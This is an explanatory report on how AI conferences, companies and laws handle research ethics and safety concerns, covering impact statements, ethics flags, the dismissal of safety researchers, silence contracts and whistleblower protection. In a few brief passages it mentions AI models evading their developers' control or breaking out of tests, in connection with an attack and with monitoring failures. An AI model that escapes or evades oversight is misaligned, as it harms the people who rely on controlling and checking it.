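NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The new programme chairs explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. They introduced a list of questions, including whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. "No" was an acceptable answer, and reviewers were supposed to reward honesty. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine, but Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could use the extra page for something else.

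Once authors no longer had to discuss societal impact, many stopped. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of it in only 768 papers from 2021, or 33%, whereas about 90% of authors had written at least something the year before. The comparison is rough, because a program searched for phrases such as "broader impact" and could have missed discussions in other words. The researchers checked a dozen of the papers the program had passed over and found no such discussion. Even allowing for some error, more than half of authors seem to have written about societal impact in 2020 only because they had to.

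Liu and colleagues read 231 of the statements that researchers volunteered in 2021 and found that only 26 proposed a way to reduce the harm. Five described something the authors had already done about it. Authors often attributed the danger to others, such as malicious users or whoever supplied biased data.

NeurIPS still uses a checklist. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to check whether research is reproducible, includes a completed one. Its authors answered "Yes" to the question about both positive and negative effects and justified their answer in two sentences.

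These studies measured what authors wrote, not what they researched afterward. Nanayakkara and colleagues said it was too early to know whether the statements had changed anyone's research, and suggested interviewing authors later.

### What authors do after an ethics flag

NeurIPS also introduced ethics reviews in 2020. A reviewer who sees an ethical problem can flag the paper, and specialists then examine it. In the first year the chairs sent 13 flagged papers with good technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data.

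In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 NeurIPS submissions for ethics review, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* by Bengio, Raji and colleagues. The conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who mostly asked authors to discuss a problem more fully. It accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes, and all eight were eventually accepted. It rejected one other paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not have fixed the problem in time.

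Reviewers did not flag papers very consistently. That year NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees as an experiment. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 of the papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The chairs also found papers that everyone had missed, including some that used data sets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

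Inconsistent flags matter because researchers usually resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed such papers to see whether the criticism had any lasting effect. They used ICLR because it publishes reviews even for papers it rejects. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had ethics flags, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for possible later versions by title, author and abstract, then read each pair to confirm that it was the same project, which left 446 resubmissions.

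They then compared the part of the paper that the reviewer had criticised with the same part of the new version.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors made real changes in 76 papers, such as adding safety tests, obtaining consent, removing personal identifiers or restricting access to data. The research itself stayed the same in the other 370 (83%).

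The team also read the full reviews and replies for 25 cases. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview, and one described review as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a conference rule changes research, but the 17% could be too high or too low. Authors revise their methods for many reasons, and without a comparison group of unflagged papers, nobody can tell how many of the 76 would have changed anyway. But the study could not count researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it left out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, some of which may have been changed to get in. Flags cover plagiarism-like misconduct, privacy and fairness as well as dangerous uses,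 so the result may not apply to research that makes frontier models more capable.

Timing probably explains much of the weak effect. By the time a reviewer sees a paper, the authors have collected the data and run the experiments. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) made this criticism of conference requirements in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* and described an alternative at Stanford University, which required researchers to complete an ethics review before receiving certain grants. In a survey, 58% of researchers who had completed the review said it influenced their project's design. Researchers may exaggerate how open they are to criticism, but at that stage they could still change their plans. Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review ethics earlier, and to require authors to disclose previous flags confidentially when they resubmit.

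### Whether workshops change research

Attendance figures can't show whether workshops change what researchers work on, because attendees may go back to the projects they already had. Counts of safety papers can't show this either. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that AI safety research had grown by 315% between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. Conferences may have contributed to that growth, but so did new funding, and language models gave researchers far more to study.

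A better test would compare what workshop attendees and similar people who narrowly missed an invitation published over the next two years. Organisers who turn away many applicants already have most of the names needed. Without such a comparison, a growing programme of safety workshops is weak evidence of influence, because organisers also add workshops on subjects researchers have already taken up.

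Sceptics also object that these meetings attract people who are already convinced. Abuhamad and Rheault observed that people might consider workshops "niche", whereas the impact-statement rule applied to more than 9,000 submissions at once. The invitation-only meetings are even more selective, so FAR.AI is unlikely to find many indifferent engineers through them. kyungeunlim, who attended the London workshop and wrote *My First AI Safety Workshop*, held a fellowship that accepts fewer than 1% of applicants, and estimated that about 15% of the fellows who applied for the workshop got in.

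Such a meeting can still be useful if its purpose is collaboration. The same attendee scheduled three or four one-to-one meetings a day. Safety staff from rival companies who have met like this can more easily write a joint paper or agree on a common test, neither of which requires converting anyone. But most of the engineers who train the models will be in the main conference hall, so a prize for safety papers in the main programme might reach more of them than another private workshop would.

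The other common objection is that conferences depend on the companies they might criticise. Google, Microsoft and Meta have all sponsored NeurIPS, and company researchers write and review many of its papers. In 2020, 13% of accepted papers had an author from Google, and about a third had authors from both companies and universities. Prunkl and colleagues worried that authors would concentrate on minor risks that did not threaten their employers. Researchers opted out of the impact statement for 7% of papers written entirely by company researchers, compared with 11% of purely academic ones, but that difference is based on only eight opt-outs and does not measure whether researchers wrote anything their employers would dislike.

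Specialist meetings may depend less on company money. The Oxford conference's named sponsor was MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. But organisers of specialist meetings still need companies to let staff attend and speak. Victoria Krakovna, a Google DeepMind scientist, sat on the committee that planned FAR.AI's London programme. She probably made the discussion better informed, and a committee without anyone from a frontier AI company would find it harder to attract staff from those companies.

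A company can also stop criticism before it reaches a conference. In late 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She left the company in the dispute. The paper appeared the following March at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which suspended Google's sponsorship that month. FAccT was small, and its community largely sympathised with Gebru. NeurIPS would find it much harder to suspend Google's sponsorship, since it could lose hundreds of authors and reviewers as well as a sponsor if it fell out with the company.

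## Dismissals, silence agreements and whistleblower protection

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in the dispute over her paper. Since then, several other AI researchers who pressed their employers on ethics or safety have also lost their jobs. The companies have nearly always given a different reason, usually a breach of confidentiality rules. The dispute that both sides have described in the most detail began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

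### How OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

All three dealt with outside organisations as part of their jobs. Korbak worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation and had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy. Balesni was promoting the industry standard on monitorability and had helped found Apollo Research in 2023. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

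They had also criticised the company or its industry in public. thezvi quotes a post in which Balesni, while still at OpenAI, put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Within weeks of The Information's September story about Astra, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker, and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set those chats to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called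 all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and fired them. In a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

Each remembers a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only in conversation, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the only reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and IT didn't remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake because her phone combined the two inboxes, and that she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no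 problem with the access itself.

On 8 October Korbak and two colleagues published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was following them, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt. Besides their requests about outside auditors and monitorability, the three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

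OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express prints in full. They said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and referred to a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They also wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but the Associated Press (2026) noted that it gave no more specific reason.

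### What is agreed and what is missing

Neither side disputes that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, or that METR had hired Greenblatt to help it read the records of the attack. Korbak therefore had a work reason to talk to Greenblatt, and he used both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal to do so. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal, though its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

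The two sides disagree about whether any of the three mishandled information and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. Nobody has said publicly what the sensitive information was, who leaked the story, or what the further breach of trust was. The researchers mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

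All three were outspoken, which is suspicious, but a leak inquiry that was not meant to punish critics could easily have had the same result. Suppose that 200 employees chat with outsiders on unapproved apps, and 20 of them campaign for safety. If investigators check the phones of only the 30 of them who know the suspected leaker, and all 20 campaigners are in that group, two-thirds of the people caught will be campaigners, even though campaigners broke the rule no more often than anyone else. To show retaliation, one would want to know how OpenAI treated other staff with the same messages on their phones.

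OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, and thezvi accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons for this. Those reasons would explain a vague public statement, but not why the researchers, by their own account, never received a written explanation of what they had done. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have a strong incentive to deny it, so a denial can do little to reassure the remaining staff.

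Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. By early December there was no sign of a public answer, a lawsuit by the researchers or an independent finding about the dismissals.

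The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but it has not done so. They had more reason to fear that it would narrow outside auditors' access, though OpenAI might have limited METR's access anyway to protect its trade secrets.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. When Google made demands over the paper, she asked who had objected and why, and said she would work out a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also sent a group of colleagues an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. On 2 December 2020 a manager wrote that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with how it expected a manager to behave. Gebru replied publicly that she had not resigned.

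Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers on similarly short notice. The paper later passed peer review at FAccT, which suggests its scholarship was adequate, though a company can object to a paper on other grounds. Gebru's conditions and her email also gave Google reasons to part with her that had little to do with the paper's content.

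Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethical AI team with Gebru, then looked for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly. According to press reports, she used a program to search her own work messages. In January 2021 Google locked her account, saying it had detected someone copying thousands of files and sharing them with outside accounts. It fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

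Both accounts of Mitchell's case could be true. Someone who suspects mistreatment has to collect evidence, and that evidence usually belongs to the company. A rule against copying documents may be reasonable, but the people most determined to prove a complaint may break it.

Google did not give either woman her job back, but their departures had consequences for the company. About 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and Sundar Pichai apologised for the doubts her exit had raised among staff. In February Google said it would change how it handled sensitive departures. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April.

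### Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, where Izmailov had also spent time. It was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate. After a security incident he sent it to some board members, and HR gave him a formal warning. He said the leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He had removed what he thought was sensitive, but the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or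 2028. He said such sharing was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company had told him the security memo was a major reason for firing him.

OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner's case resembles that of the three researchers in 2026. In both, a safety researcher shared an edited document with outsiders, believing that the company's customs allowed it, and learned otherwise from investigators. But Aschenbrenner says he learned exactly which document had got him into trouble, so outsiders can judge whether the offence was serious. As thezvi observes, this detail made OpenAI look worse. The company may have concluded that it was better off saying less.

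The financial cost to these researchers is hard to judge from outside, but dismissal did not end their careers. Gebru founded a research institute within a year, Mitchell went to Hugging Face, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. They were all well known when they left, and a little-known engineer would find it harder to explain to her next employer why a company had accused her of mishandling secrets.

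### The contracts that tied shares to silence

OpenAI had a more systematic way of keeping former staff quiet. It paid employees partly in equity, a claim on the company's future value, which vested over several years. Employees would normally expect to keep vested equity after leaving, because they have already earned it.

OpenAI's equity documents required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The release barred them from ever criticising the company and from disclosing that this non-disparagement agreement existed. Companies often offer severance pay in return for such an agreement, but OpenAI was offering equity that employees already owned. Some had only seven days to decide whether to sign.

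Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He was risking nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He mentioned in an online discussion that he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the contracts in Vox.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Piper published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. A day later OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and that it released them from their non-disparagement agreements, unless those agreements were mutual.

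This is strong evidence that exposure worked. Kokotajlo had objected to one clause, and OpenAI dropped it within a week of the first article. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so it might have changed the contracts for future leavers anyway. But it had not told the people who had already signed, and it probably would not have released them all that week if nobody had published the documents. OpenAI also had good reason to concede, because doing so cost it very little money and the contracts were damaging its reputation with the researchers it wanted to hire.

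Kokotajlo could not have done this alone. He refused to sign, at a financial cost, other former employees provided documents, and a journalist reported both. Private complaints would probably have achieved less, because most people who knew about the contracts had promised not to discuss them.

In July, after the reversal, The Washington Post reported a complaint about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The complainants said the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up rewards that the law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

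Anthropic changed its contracts at about the same time. Replying to a critic that July, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied silence to vested equity, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. It had been removing them since 1 June and promised not to enforce the old ones against anyone with a safety concern. The timing suggests that Anthropic reviewed its agreements because of OpenAI's embarrassment.

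### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Neel Nanda were among those who signed by name. Six signatories, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

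They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
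4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

No frontier AI company seems to have adopted all four of the letter's principles. OpenAI had already given up its non-disparagement agreements, and it answered the letter by pointing to an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 it issued a policy that forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns. That month Anthropic added promises to its responsible scaling policy that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to a senior officer, and that the company would not use non-disparagement terms that might discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Both companies thus accepted most of the principle on criticism and part of the one on anonymous reporting, though a company hotline is not the independent channel the signatories wanted.

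The principle on confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide for herself whether other methods had failed. A rival's spy could also claim its protection. The signatories tried to limit this by saying staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists.

The October 2026 dispute was about the trade-secret exception to the principle on open criticism. OpenAI says it welcomes criticism and that the three researchers mishandled information. The researchers say they protected trade secrets and lost their jobs for talking. A company can endorse the principle and still decide afterward which conversations went too far.

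### What the law covers

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that a law doesn't forbid, so a safety advocate needs a specific law to protect her. Labour law covers some joint complaints about working conditions. Whistleblower laws cover certain reports of wrongdoing or danger, even by one person, but they barely address petitions, refusing work or arguing with colleagues. The main question for AI staff is whether they have to show that the company broke a law to be protected.

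| Law | Whom it protects | Where they can report | Danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier AI staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Only if it could be catastrophic |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Congress, the Justice Department, the employer | Yes |
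| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | The employer, public authorities, sometimes the public | Mostly indirectly |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Workers | The employer and regulators; others under stricter conditions | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety |

SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the act, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The largest developers must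 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give their directors a quarterly summary of reports.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards. This part of the law may not protect a recruiter or product engineer who comes across alarming test results. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which covers suspected violations of the law.

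The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI probably held the kind of job that SB 53 covers. If they told their managers that unreadable models could lead to a catastrophe, the law might protect those warnings. It would not protect their conversations with Greenblatt or METR, because neither is a public authority or part of the company. It also does not cover someone who goes to a newspaper. Safety researchers therefore get the least legal protection when they work with outside experts, which is how they do much of their work.

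SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If the company says it fired her for mishandling documents, a court could ask whether it had also fired employees who did the same thing but raised no concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

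### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken the law. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* explains that workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. According to Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to go further, the bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration.

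They illustrate the gap with the Hugging Face attack. If an OpenAI employee had seen that a model might break out of its test and had warned a government agency, existing federal law might not have protected her, because the statute that covers such dangers applies only to government employees. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception.

The example is close to what seems to have happened. In their October letter, the House Democrats cite a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. These employees had already told their bosses, and they needed someone else to tell more than they needed legal protection. A law that made it safe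 to call a regulator might have given them that, though the regulator would also have needed the power and expertise to act.

Chuck Grassley's Senate office lists 22 groups that support the bill in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but the bill has moved slowly. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If neither version passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

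Another legislative route could weaken some of the protections staff already have. A bipartisan House draft from June would have protected whistleblowers but, for three years, overridden state laws on developing AI models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. That might have affected parts of SB 53. A revised outline, published on 19 November, would generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but it is not yet clear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

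### Rules in Europe

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, even if they were wrong. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

The directive covers only breaches of the law, but under the AI Act, ignoring a danger is often a breach. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a worker who reports that her employer is ignoring such a risk is probably reporting a violation. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes a little further. It treats it as a sign of a healthy company that people who tell the authorities about systemic risks don't face retaliation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google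 signed the code, while Meta refused. These rules may not help an engineer in San Francisco much. She can send a report to Brussels, but if she is fired for it, European law is unlikely to get her job back.

Since 1998, British law has protected workers who report danger. A worker qualifies if she reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed problems, such as a risk to anyone's health or safety. A DeepMind researcher in London who warned her manager that a model could help people make a pathogen would very likely qualify, even if releasing the model was legal. A contract can't take this protection away, and there is no cap on what a tribunal can award her if she is unfairly dismissed for the warning. If she posted the warning online, she would have to meet much stricter conditions, for example that she feared retaliation or had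 already told her employer, and that going public was reasonable.

### Whether dismissals silence other staff

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next, without being told why. Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, warned staff at every AI company that they could lose their jobs at any moment. These are second-hand reports from people who are angry with the company or were already campaigning against its practices. But employees who had become afraid to speak would be unlikely to give their names to a reporter, so better evidence may not exist yet.

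thezvi noticed that OpenAI's staff said nothing in public about the dismissals in the first days. A month earlier several of them had argued openly about whether Astra was safe to monitor. The contrast fits the idea that people were frightened. It also fits ordinary caution, because employees rarely comment on a colleague's dismissal while lawyers may be involved.

OpenAI's exit contracts offer a cleaner comparison. If they had been keeping people quiet, criticism should have increased after the company dropped them, and the *Right to Warn* letter appeared 12 days later, with several former OpenAI employees among its named signatories. But some of them had been willing to speak before, and the resignations from the Superalignment team that May had given everyone more to say. Still, a lifelong ban on criticism with a million dollars or more at stake almost certainly had some effect.

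Dismissals can also provoke the staff who remain. More Google employees rallied behind Gebru than had ever publicly objected to large language models, and other staff learned that the Project Nimbus contract existed when Google fired employees over it. After October 2026, fear of unfair discipline became one of the arguments for forming a union. A dismissal might therefore lead to more joint letters and fewer frank conversations with an outside evaluator. That could be bad for safety, since an evaluator can learn more from talking to a worried engineer than from seeing her name on a letter.

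Much of the harm probably comes from employees not knowing what they are allowed to say. An employee who knows she may discuss test methods with METR but not model designs can follow that rule. If she knows only that three colleagues broke a rule, but not what the rule was, she may avoid METR altogether. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo is clearer about who may talk freely, so the employees on its approved list should feel safer than they did in October.

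Better figures may come from California, where from 2027 the attorney general is due to publish yearly totals of the reports that SB 53 protects. But the totals will look the same whether a company's staff report nothing because there are no problems or because the company has frightened them.
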